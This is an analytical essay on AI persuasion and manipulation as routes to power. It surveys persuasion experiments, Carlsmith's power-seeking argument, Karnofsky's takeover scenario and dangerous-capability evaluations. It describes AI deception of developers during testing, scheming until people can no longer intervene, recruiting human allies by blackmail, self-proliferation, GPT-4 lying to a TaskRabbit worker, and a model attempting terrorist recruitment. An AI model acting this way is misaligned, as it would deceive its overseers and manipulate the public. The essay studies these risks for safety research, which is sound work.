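People could lose control of their own future if machines held most of society's persuasive power. Human beliefs might come to depend on the few people who run the machines, or on whatever the machines' incentives reward. For example, people might adopt beliefs that make them more predictable or more profitable as customers. Burtell and Woodside cite Bostrom among those who warn of power-seeking AI, but people could lose control in this way without any person or machine seeking it. AI safety researchers often use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Here, people might still be able to switch the systems off but not want to.

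### Is persuasion easy to train for?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that allow a fairly direct test of Barnes's claim about training. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with 19 language models about political issues from a set of 707. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no such conversation. The "points" below are points on the 0 to 100 scale.

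Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used in initial training raised persuasiveness by about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after this, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The team then tried two training methods to make models more persuasive. Having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment made no clear difference. The second method was much closer to what Barnes had described. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a separate "reward model" to predict how far a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the AI drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made open-source models, which anyone can download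 and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. A small version of Meta's Llama went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

So persuasion seems easy to reward, at least in short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues needed fewer than 0.2% of the 30 million chats that Barnes thought $100 million would buy, and their result suggests that groups without much money could also build persuasive systems. But the gains were modest, and smaller still for models that companies had already trained extensively. For those, the reward model added only about 0.6 points on average, and nothing in one of the two experiments. The researchers think a reward model with more varied replies to choose from would do better.

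Changing the model's instructions, or prompting, worked about as well. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from political psychology, such as reframing an issue in moral terms, did worse than the simple instruction. Barnes had guessed that persuading most people was largely a matter of rhetorical flourish, empathy and seeming to belong to the right group. Tailoring the arguments to each participant added less than half a point on average, though Burtell and Woodside had expected personalised messages to be especially powerful.

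The researchers used an AI fact-checker to assess 466,769 claims made by the models, after comparing its ratings with those of human professionals. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model reduced the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. The team estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive options would have a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

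This is roughly what Barnes would have predicted, but the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model makes more mistakes simply because it fits more than 25 claims into a short conversation. The more persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate. That would fit Barnes's warning that ordinary user feedback can teach an assistant to persuade, but the researchers could not see how OpenAI had trained either version.

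### From attitudes to political power

Average agreement can rise by ten points without anyone changing sides. If everyone in a group moves from 30 to 40 on the scale, all of them still disagree. The effect also fades, and a month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained about 36% to 42% of it. The researchers were also paying people to take part, whereas a real campaign would have to find voters willing to spend nine minutes discussing pensions with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be the most important limit on AI persuasion. But Barnes's companions and assistants would influence people over months by being pleasant or useful, and an experiment with short conversations can't measure how well that would work.

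Political power also depends on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to support various causes, partly by signing real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but the worst of the eight at getting signatures.

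There were too few combinations to rule out a moderate correlation. Still, anyone who tests only attitudes could easily overlook the system that is best at getting people to act. The team also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A party could therefore use AI to get its existing supporters to protest without changing many minds, and a survey of attitudes might barely detect the effect.

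Signing a petition is very different from giving somebody power, and an effect measured in isolation may vanish in a real contest. If two parties have equally persuasive chatbots, each may cancel out much of the other's effect. A survey average is also a poor guide to Sotala's head of state, who might have advisers and be much harder or easier to persuade than most people. Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a result about skill in conversation. How much power that skill brings depends on whom the AI can talk to, what those people can do, and whether anyone can stop them.

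## Carlsmith: persuasion among many routes to power

Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, studied how AI abilities in general might turn into power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he considered whether AI systems could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity by 2070. Like Bostrom, he had in mind an AI that acts for its own ends. His estimates leave out cases where AI gives the wrong people too much power, so his argument does not cover most of the persuasion tools that worried Kokotajlo and Barnes.

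He uses Bostrom's idea twice, first to define the AIs he is worried about and later to describe how they might gain power.

### An AI can be dangerous without being persuasive

Carlsmith calls these AIs APS systems, for advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An AI has advanced capabilities if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and "social persuasion/manipulation".

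Because Carlsmith says "some set", no single task is necessary. An AI that designs weapons better than any engineer and can break into most computer networks could qualify even if it were very bad at persuading people. Unlike Bostrom, Carlsmith doesn't assume that such an AI could learn to persuade by improving itself.

Carlsmith's wording leaves open whether persuasion alone would be enough for an AI to count as advanced. An AI that could outdo every diplomat and campaigner might qualify, since people with those skills often gain power. But it wouldn't necessarily be a serious threat. Carlsmith deliberately included some fairly weak systems in his definition, and he doubts that any level of capability is both necessary and sufficient for the risk.

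Carlsmith also compares the AI with the best human persuaders, whereas Bostrom compared it with the people it is trying to persuade. The two standards can give different answers, because an AI could be better than every human negotiator and still fail to persuade a stubborn general. It could also fool a lonely guard without lying as well as the best con artists.

The 2026 result that AI out-persuades expert humans in text conversations fits Carlsmith's comparison well but covers only part of his definition. The skill must also bring significant power, and the AI must be able to do almost all of the task without human help. Besides winning arguments, a political campaign must choose whom to approach, raise money and keep its allies.

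The other two properties concern what the AI does with its abilities. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, based on a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining power, for example by stopping people from turning the AI off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board. A chatbot that writes highly persuasive propaganda on request may have neither property.

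Carlsmith's argument has six premises. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
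4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, say over a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

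Carlsmith doesn't give persuasion its own probability. It could matter to several premises, since an AI might qualify as advanced partly because it is persuasive, then use that skill to get itself deployed and to find allies. We therefore can't tell from these estimates how much of the risk Carlsmith attributes to manipulation.

### From a list of skills to a list of needs

Carlsmith later lists eleven factors and mechanisms that could affect whether a misaligned AI succeeds in gaining power: capability enhancement, secrecy, hacking, computing power, financial resources, automated infrastructure, human labour, social influence, technology development, coordination and destructive capacity. He says in a footnote that this part of his report draws on Bostrom's discussion of superpowers.

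Some of Bostrom's superpowers are easy to recognise here. Hacking keeps its name, and technology research becomes technology development. Intelligence amplification resembles capability enhancement, and economic productivity resembles financial resources. Strategizing has no entry, presumably because an APS system can plan strategically by definition. Social manipulation has no single entry either, but Carlsmith discusses its uses in different places, usually alongside other ways of getting the same result.

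| What the AI wants | Where Carlsmith discusses it | Manipulative means | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to work for it | Human labour | Deception, highly optimised content | Payment, honest promises, threats |
| Influence over politics and institutions | Social influence | Distorting public debate, spreading mistrust | Lobbying, support for chosen candidates |
| To avoid notice | Secrecy | Impersonating people, using a shell company | Working where there is little monitoring |
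| To be deployed | Deception, in his chapter on deployment | Pretending to share its developers' aims | Being useful |

Carlsmith lists persuasion under human labour, as one of four ways to get people to do things, along with payment, promises and coercion. Bostrom kept bought influence separate, but Carlsmith groups payment with persuasion because either can supply a worker. The grouping helps anyone planning defences, because training laboratory staff to resist clever arguments won't do much good if the AI can hire someone else. But it also makes persuasive skill harder to isolate, since an AI could control thousands of workers without persuading any of them.

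An AI's need for human workers will also change over time. Carlsmith thinks that automated factories, laboratories and weapons would be much easier for an AI to control than ones that need people, and that there may be many more of them by the time APS systems exist. An AI might then not need to persuade factory workers, or an accomplice like the one who served as "legs and hands" in Bostrom's scenario, but it might still have to persuade whoever could cut off the electricity.

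Social influence covers much more than recruiting workers. An AI might manipulate political and moral debate, and Carlsmith mentions Russia's intervention in the 2016 American election as an example. It might also steer research towards technology it could use, get regulators to drop certain kinds of monitoring, or help a dictator. Political routes matter more to Carlsmith than they did to Bostrom, because the AIs Carlsmith considers may be much weaker than a superintelligence. If an AI can't gain power by inventing new technology, it may have to work through existing governments and companies.

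Secrecy and persuasion can sometimes replace each other. An AI that pretends to be an ordinary company may not need anyone to support its real aims. Carlsmith also suggests that an AI might eventually operate in the open if enough people supported or tolerated it.

Carlsmith says he lists resources and obstacles partly to show that it is hard to get from seeking power to having it. An AI that is brilliant at research may still need laboratories, workers and months of experiments, which would be hard to hide. Better computer chips may require a factory that costs billions of dollars. Persuasion could help an AI obtain some of these things, but a persuasive AI with no money and nobody to talk to would be in a weak position.

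A misaligned AI might also be unwilling to use some of the means on the list. Carlsmith imagines developers who train an AI not to harm people directly but fail to remove its desire for power. Training could likewise stop an AI from manipulating people without removing that desire. An AI that never lied could still seek power by paying people or making them promises it meant to keep.

### Deceiving people who want to deploy an AI

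Unlike Bostrom's gatekeeper, the decision-makers in Carlsmith's discussion of deception are testing an AI they hope to use. An AI with long-term goals of its own has a reason to want to be deployed, because deployment would give it more influence over the world. It therefore has reasons to behave well during testing, be as useful as possible and convince people that it shares their aims.

This kind of manipulation might involve very little rhetoric. An AI that produced good vaccine designs and never broke a rule could win more trust than one that argued eloquently for its own release. An AI might also appeal to people's concern about how they treat AIs. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI would have a reason to do this whether or not the concern was legitimate, and he expects that it sometimes would be. Even a sound moral argument could therefore be part of a plan to gain power, which people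 would miss if they judged only the argument. But if they dismissed every such argument as manipulation, they might mistreat an AI that deserved better.

Developers will know that AIs might deceive them, and Carlsmith expects early attempts to be as easy to spot as a child's lies. He worries that methods that work on weak systems may fail on strong ones. If developers penalise an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and a more capable AI would be better at judging which lies those are. So if developers catch fewer lies in each new model, the models may have become more honest or just better at lying. Carlsmith does not conclude that people will be fooled, and he thinks some AIs might help detect deception by others.

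People might also deploy a dangerous AI without being deceived. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be much cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of both. A pandemic would create strong pressure to use them, and politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it. Sotala had also described people who knowingly release an AI, but Carlsmith's example makes it easier to see why even cautious people might do so.

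Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had analysed arguments about AI risk, reviewed the report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He wrote that the part that most changed his views was the discussion of why people might use systems they knew to be misaligned. If Carlsmith is right that people might do this, better lie detection would remove only some of the risk from deployment.

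### Ability and opposition

According to Carlsmith, whether an AI gains power depends on its absolute capability and on the strength of the constraints and opposition it faces. In support, he cites chapter 31 of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which distinguishes "supercapabilities" from "superpowers". A supercapability is an ability far beyond the human level, and it gives an AI a superpower only if others don't have it too. Drexler expected very advanced abilities to be available through many AI services, which might leave no single AI with an advantage.

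Suppose an AI could have talked almost any government minister of 2021 into almost anything. Twenty years later, every minister has an equally capable AI adviser that checks claims and points out tricks. The first AI still has the supercapability, because it is as persuasive as before. But it may have lost its power over ministers, while a night guard with no such adviser would be as vulnerable as before.

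The distinction is therefore useful for social manipulation, but we have to apply it to each target separately. Equally persuasive AIs elsewhere can help a target only if they can reach the target and the target trusts them. Manipulation may therefore be harder to defend against than hacking, since a warning about a liar helps only those who believe it, while a software fix can protect every computer that installs it.

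Carlsmith expects future societies to be much better than the world of 2021 at detecting and limiting bad behaviour by AIs, partly because they will have AI to help them. A misaligned AI might also have to compete with other misaligned AIs, though they might cooperate instead. He also warns against treating "better than human" as "arbitrarily capable". An AI could be more persuasive than anyone who has ever lived and still be unable to persuade a loyal officer to commit treason.

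This affects his three-part definition of APS systems, which Garfinkel found inelegant. Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that he had tied "advanced" to today's world on purpose, to allow for a future in which APS systems exist but gain little power because everyone has improved their defences. He also wanted to exclude an AI that can foresee how a plan would turn out but doesn't use plans to pursue objectives of its own.

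Carlsmith's "advanced capabilities" are closer to supercapabilities, while Garfinkel's definition requires an AI to have real opportunities to gain power. An AI that could have swung any election in 2021 might still count as advanced by Carlsmith's standard in 2040, even if voters had learned to ignore it. Carlsmith's standard lets researchers assess an AI's ability without first predicting how well society will defend itself, but they would still have to study those defences separately to judge how dangerous the AI was.

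### Could many ordinary persuaders be enough?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky first restates Bostrom's argument, including the claim that a superintelligence could manipulate human psychology. He then argues that AIs might not need superhuman ability in any area, because AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together.

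His calculation relies on a report by Ajeya Cotra and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. Training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run copies for a total of

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. This is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and do research on how to run more copies on the same hardware.

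These AIs would still need somewhere to operate where people couldn't switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or genuine promises. They could say, for example, that they would probably end up in charge and would then treat their helpers better. The allies could rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because humans would officially own it, the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger. The AIs might also use threats to make political leaders, or the heads of companies that run many AIs, cooperate.

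None of this requires an AI to be more persuasive than a capable person. A large number of AIs could partly make up for limited skill by approaching more people, but that would also make secrecy harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AIs approach a million people, one in 10,000 agrees to help, and one in 100 reports the approach. The AIs gain 100 allies, but the authorities receive 10,000 reports. AIs that judged character better could find the same 100 allies by approaching far fewer people. So the psychological modelling in Bostrom's category would be valuable even to a very large population of AIs.

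Karnofsky's argument depends more heavily than Carlsmith's on coordination among AIs. He asks readers to suppose that humans "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that work together to overthrow them, and leaves the explanation for later posts. His answer to people who expect a balance of power between AIs relies largely on this supposition. He says a balance won't help if AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against them, because the outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. But if half of the 300 million copies stayed loyal and reported every attempt to recruit them, a revolt would be much harder. Carlsmith lists coordination as one possible advantage of AIs, and expects people to have some AIs on their side.

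Limiting the number of AIs might not remove the danger. Karnofsky describes a world where people run only a few human-level AIs but plenty of computing power is for sale. One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a handful of people and earn money to rent more computing power. To an outsider, this might look like an ordinary group of investors renting computers. Even a small amount of manipulation matters in this scenario because it helps the AI gain more computing power.

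Karnofsky treats manipulation as a way AIs could defeat humanity, not as defeat itself. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He writes that if AI's effects on propaganda and misinformation were the biggest concern, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. Kokotajlo and Barnes would object that a society that can't think clearly may never act to stop the AIs he fears.

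### Would training produce a manipulator?

Garfinkel disagreed with Carlsmith most about the third premise, on how hard it will be to build AIs that don't seek power. He gave it a 15% probability, compared with Carlsmith's 40%, and his answers implied an overall risk of 0.4%. He thought that if people consistently gave negative feedback for violent or coercive behaviour, training was unlikely to produce an AI that tried to take over the world. He argued that a harmless personal assistant would probably have to go through stages of clumsy violence and minor manipulation before it became capable of taking over, and that its trainers would surely notice and penalise this behaviour.

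Garfinkel thought it was an open question whether a murderous AI would be more like a plane crash, which happens unless engineers work hard to prevent it, or like exploding trousers, which don't happen unless somebody fills the pockets with gunpowder.

This argument seems stronger for violence than for manipulation. A trainer can usually tell that an AI has threatened somebody, but a trainer whom the AI has manipulated may think it was helpful and reward it. Garfinkel discusses an AI that was supposed to grasp an object and instead learned to look as if it were grasping one, because that was enough to win human judges' approval. He considers it a stretch to generalise from that to world conquest. It is less of a stretch to generalise to an assistant that learns to sound trustworthy, which was one of Barnes's worries about training on customers' ratings.

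In his reply, Carlsmith said he was less worried about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. An AI trained to do science might develop the goal of learning as much as possible, realise that people would stop it from using force to pursue this, and decide to behave well until they could no longer stop it. Its trainers would see only a helpful assistant, and each reward could strengthen its scheming. Carlsmith accepted that this was a fairly specific story, and said he would feel a lot better if he knew that such deception would never happen.

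Garfinkel also pointed out that capable planners needn't be ambitious. Someone who spends most days on the sofa playing video games makes plans and understands power, but doesn't try to seize it. Carlsmith replied that the real challenge is to build a system that is just as harmless but far better than people at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion. He conceded that some excellent scientists and engineers seem unambitious, so great ability in those fields may not bring a desire for power. He didn't say whether the same was true of people who are exceptionally good at manipulation.

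In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agreed with Carlsmith that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. Carlsmith had noted that multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives a lower bound, because AIs could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. For example, people might deploy an AI that didn't look attractive, or a system that fell short of his definition might still seek power.

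Garfinkel's other main difficulty was that he couldn't picture how misaligned AIs would exert power or how humanity would lose it. He asked whether different AIs might take a little more control each year. Carlsmith put more weight on two faster possibilities. In one, a group of AIs gains a decisive strategic advantage and takes nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned AIs around the world gain power in various ways over a few years, without a coordinated rebellion, while people fail to organise a response.

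Carlsmith was more hopeful about slower scenarios, because people would have time to notice the problem and work together to stop it. But an AI might use social influence to spread so much mistrust that people couldn't agree there was a problem, even if it never persuaded anyone to take its side.

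## The 2023 lists: persuasion, deception and political strategy separated

Carlsmith discussed manipulation wherever it might help an AI gain power. Two years later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed dangerous abilities that AI developers could test for. The list has separate entries for deception, for persuasion and manipulation, and for political strategy, rather than one entry for social manipulation.

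The paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They include Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, and Garfinkel, who thought a takeover was much less likely than Carlsmith did. People can agree that developers should test their models without agreeing on how likely a takeover is.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers run experiments to learn whether a model could cause extreme harm (dangerous capability evaluations) and whether it is inclined to (alignment evaluations). They would use the results to decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it and how to secure it.

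"Model evaluation for extreme risks" classes harm as extreme if it involves, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, a much lower threshold than Sotala's ten million deaths. The definition also covers severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states or a significant decline in the quality of public debate. Persuasion alone could therefore cause extreme harm, even if nobody died and no AI seized power.

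The paper's table lists nine dangerous capabilities. The last column below adds the closest of Bostrom's superpowers.

| Capability | What the model could do | Closest superpower |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit security flaws without detection | Hacking |
| Deception | Deceive people and pass for a human | Social manipulation |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change what people believe and do | Social manipulation |
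| Political strategy | Help somebody gain and use political influence | Social manipulation, strategizing |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of weapons or help build new ones | Technology research |
| Long-horizon planning | Make long plans and adapt them to setbacks | Strategizing |
| AI development | Build or improve dangerous AI systems | Intelligence amplification |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and tell testing from deployment | None |
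| Self-proliferation | Break out, earn money and rent computers to run other AIs | Hacking, economic productivity, social manipulation |

The paper doesn't claim its list is complete. It leaves out abilities that are useful for almost anything, such as understanding text, although a model would need many of these to manipulate people.

### What the entries contain

A model with the deception capability can invent believable falsehoods, predict how a lie will affect somebody and keep track of what it has to hide. Saying something false by mistake, such as giving the wrong date for a treaty after confusing it with another, does not demonstrate this capability. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires a model to understand its situation, pursue goals and represent what other people believe. Representing other people's beliefs is also a large part of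 the psychological modelling in Bostrom's category.

The entry for persuasion and manipulation covers changing people's beliefs, in conversation or through social media posts, even when the new beliefs are false. It also covers promoting particular narratives and getting people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical things. Like Bostrom's category, it does not distinguish rational persuasion from trickery. A model that convinces smokers to quit with accurate statistics has this capability, and so does one that frightens pensioners into handing over their savings. Grouping them is reasonable in a list of abilities, because a model that can do one may well be able to do the other.

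Political strategy means being able to model social situations and plan well enough for "an actor" to gain and exercise political influence. The definition covers situations with several actors and a rich social context, as well as dealings between individuals. The actor might be the model itself or a minister who asks it for advice. In Bostrom's table the AI always manipulated people for its own ends, but a model that advises a minister might never speak to anyone else, so it could be an excellent strategist even if it were bad at persuading people.

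Shevlane and colleagues don't specify how good a model has to be at any of these. Bostrom and Carlsmith both required much more than ordinary skill, but a model that is merely "effective" at shaping beliefs, the 2023 table's word, might be no better than a competent advertising agency. Shevlane and colleagues recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can see when a model is approaching a dangerous level.

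One of Bostrom's main uses of manipulation, escape, is listed under self-proliferation rather than in any of these three entries. The self-proliferation entry describes a model that breaks out of its local environment by exploiting a software flaw or "suborning an engineer". To suborn somebody is to induce them to do wrong, for instance with a bribe, so this is much like Bostrom's story about the gatekeeper. Sotala also separated escape from other uses of manipulation, but he kept the same name for both, which made the connection obvious. A developer who read only the 2023 entry for persuasion could miss that the same skill might help a model escape.

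### Why divide the category?

The paper does not explicitly argue for this division, but its aims suggest why separate entries would be useful. The authors wanted developers to be able to test each capability in a particular model. A single test for everything from fooling a guard to influencing a government would be very hard to design. It is easier to test whether a model can keep a secret under questioning, or to measure how far people's opinions move after they talk to it. The paper's example is Make-me-say, a Google DeepMind game in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

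"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also aims for results that are relevant to both misuse and misalignment. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned. A fraudster could use a model's skill at deception on bank customers, and a misaligned model could use the same skill on its developers. The developers can measure the skill without first deciding which is more likely. Some entries are more relevant to one risk than the other. Situational awareness, for example, mainly helps a misaligned model evade oversight.

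Another reason to treat deception separately is that a model might pretend to be safe while people test it, as Carlsmith had noted. Shevlane and colleagues think researchers will eventually need evaluations that can rule out such pretence. A model that was very persuasive but always honest would be much easier to test.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) evaluates whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, regardless of whether the attempts succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, tried to persuade a user to join ISIS. An unconvincing attempt would score near zero in an experiment that measured changes in opinion, but it would still be alarming that the model had agreed to recruit for a terrorist group.

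### Building a coalition

Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, of which the Farmers hold 30, the Liberals 15 and the Greens 10. The three parties can form a majority only if they all work together, and the Farmers' leader asks an AI system to help make that happen.

The system falsely tells the Greens that the Liberals have already agreed to close the country's coal plants. It sends the Liberals a truthful and very convincing message about how many seats they would lose in a new election. It also advises the leader to approach the Greens first, because the cautious Liberals will be more willing to join once another party has. In the 2023 table, the false claim falls under deception, the convincing message under persuasion and manipulation, and the advice about whom to approach first under political strategy.

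These entries overlap. The false claim works only if the Greens care about coal, and working out what a party cares about is part of the social modelling that the table puts under political strategy. The claim is also meant to change the Greens' beliefs, so it could count as persuasion. *AI Deception* (2025) treats persuasion as one of the abilities a model uses to deceive, whereas some other taxonomies treat deception as a form of manipulation. Make-me-say is hard to classify for the same reason. Google DeepMind uses it to test manipulation, but a model is unlikely to win if it reveals its goal.

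A developer who tested each ability alone could miss a lot about how they work together. In a typical deception test, the model has to fool one person. But in coalition talks, the Greens can phone the Liberals and ask what they were told about the coal plants, so any lie might wreck the negotiations, even if the system is very good at deceiving people one at a time. A persuasion test that scored each message separately might not reveal that the system had promised the finance ministry to both parties.

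The order in which the leader approaches the parties can also matter more than how well the system writes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party has a 60% chance of accepting the Farmers' offer, but that the Liberals' chance rises to 90% once the Greens have joined. The Greens' chance stays at 60% whatever the Liberals do. If the leader starts with the Greens, the chance of a coalition is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. If the leader starts with the Liberals, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A more persuasive system might raise both 60% chances to 70% and so score higher on a persuasion test, but if it recommended starting with the Liberals, the chance of a coalition would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, which is lower than the 54% the less persuasive system could reach by starting with the Greens.

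Testing strategy alone would be misleading in a different way. A system might know exactly whom to approach but write letters so clumsy that nobody replied. It could still be harmful, because the Farmers' leader could write the letters instead.

### Combining capabilities

Shevlane and colleagues warn that the riskiest scenarios will involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and they call for research into which combinations would be worst. They also note that users, hired workers or other AIs can sometimes supply an ability that a model lacks. GPT-4 tried something like this during an evaluation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). To get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, it told a worker on the hiring website TaskRabbit that it had impaired vision. If a model can get people to solve such puzzles for it, testers who measure only its own ability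 to read images will underestimate what it can do.

The same work gives two examples of what deception might add to other capabilities. A deceptive model that was also good at planning could manipulate people over a long period, and one with situational awareness could behave differently in tests than after release.

This makes separate scores hard to interpret. A fraud that lasts for months requires deception, persuasion and planning, and a model that is moderately good at each might be able to carry it out. A company that looked only at the separate scores might conclude that the model poses a moderate risk. To check, the company would have to test the model on a whole task as well as on its parts.

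Developers also have to be careful with their test data. The authors warn that others could use it to train models in the abilities the tests are supposed to detect. The reward model that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained on their experimental conversations shows how this could work for persuasion.

### Harm that doesn't come from one model

The paper excludes what it calls structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. It describes these risks as important but argues that model evaluations reveal less about them, because they depend so much on things outside the model.

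This excludes much of what Kokotajlo and Barnes had feared. If a propagandist uses a model to flood a country with lies until people can't agree on basic facts, that is misuse, and a persuasion test might have given some warning. But a country could become just as divided if a thousand companies each released a pleasant assistant that agreed with its users, and each assistant might do nothing remarkable in a test. Both cases could seriously damage public debate, which the paper counts as an extreme harm, but its proposed tests would give much better warning of the first.

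Political strategy is hard to measure with a model evaluation because a system's ability to win influence for somebody depends on electoral law, the press and how rivals respond. A system that is very good at forming coalitions might be of little use to a politician in a country with no elections.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which appeared a month after this paper, instead sorted risks by where they come from. Its four categories are malicious use, in which people intend to do harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them; organisational risks, which are accidents at the institutions that develop and deploy AI; and rogue AIs, which people fail to control. The AI race category covers some of the structural pressures that Shevlane and colleagues had left out.

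Hendrycks and colleagues place persuasive AI under malicious use. They describe systems that send personalised disinformation to millions of people, and chatbots that learn about their users by befriending them. Whoever controlled such a chatbot could exploit that friendship to spread lies. An authoritarian government might build a "fact-checking" AI that corrected most common misconceptions but gave false answers about human rights abuses. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a small group could combine persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep power permanently.

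Some of this doesn't require malice. For instance, according to the paper, people might become completely dependent on fact-checking AIs that work exactly as intended. This would reduce people's autonomy and make them vulnerable if the AIs failed or were hacked. Barnes had raised a similar worry about automatic corrections to fake news.

Deception by an AI for its own purposes appears separately, under rogue AIs. One example is CICERO, which Meta trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players usually have to form alliances and often betray them later. CICERO learned to withhold information about its plans from supposed allies. In the terms of the 2023 table, playing Diplomacy well involves political strategy as much as deception, since a player has to choose the right allies as well as mislead them. CICERO is also an odd example of a rogue AI. Meta trained it to win a game that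 rewards betrayal, so its deceptions don't show that anyone had lost control of it.

The false claim about the coal plants could belong in any of the four categories. If the Farmers' leader ordered the lie, it was malicious use. If the system lied to pursue a goal of its own, it had gone rogue. If the leader let an unreliable system negotiate because rival parties were doing the same, competition was part of the cause. If the developers released the wrong version by accident, it was an organisational failure. A test of deceptive skill can't distinguish these cases, because the lie is the same in all of them.

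The cause of a risk affects what people should do about it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous systems to reduce malicious use, and researching how to make models honest to reduce the risk from rogue AIs. They also note that risks from different sources can make each other worse. For example, a company racing its competitors might spend less on security, and somebody might then steal its model and use it maliciously.

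### Are good forecasters good strategists?

In their entry for political strategy, Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on questions about global affairs or political negotiations. Events determine the right answers in these competitions, so a model can't get a high score by charming the judges. The test is also relevant because a political strategist needs to be good at predicting what other people will do.

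AI systems have since become very good at forecasting. In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had compared AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair.

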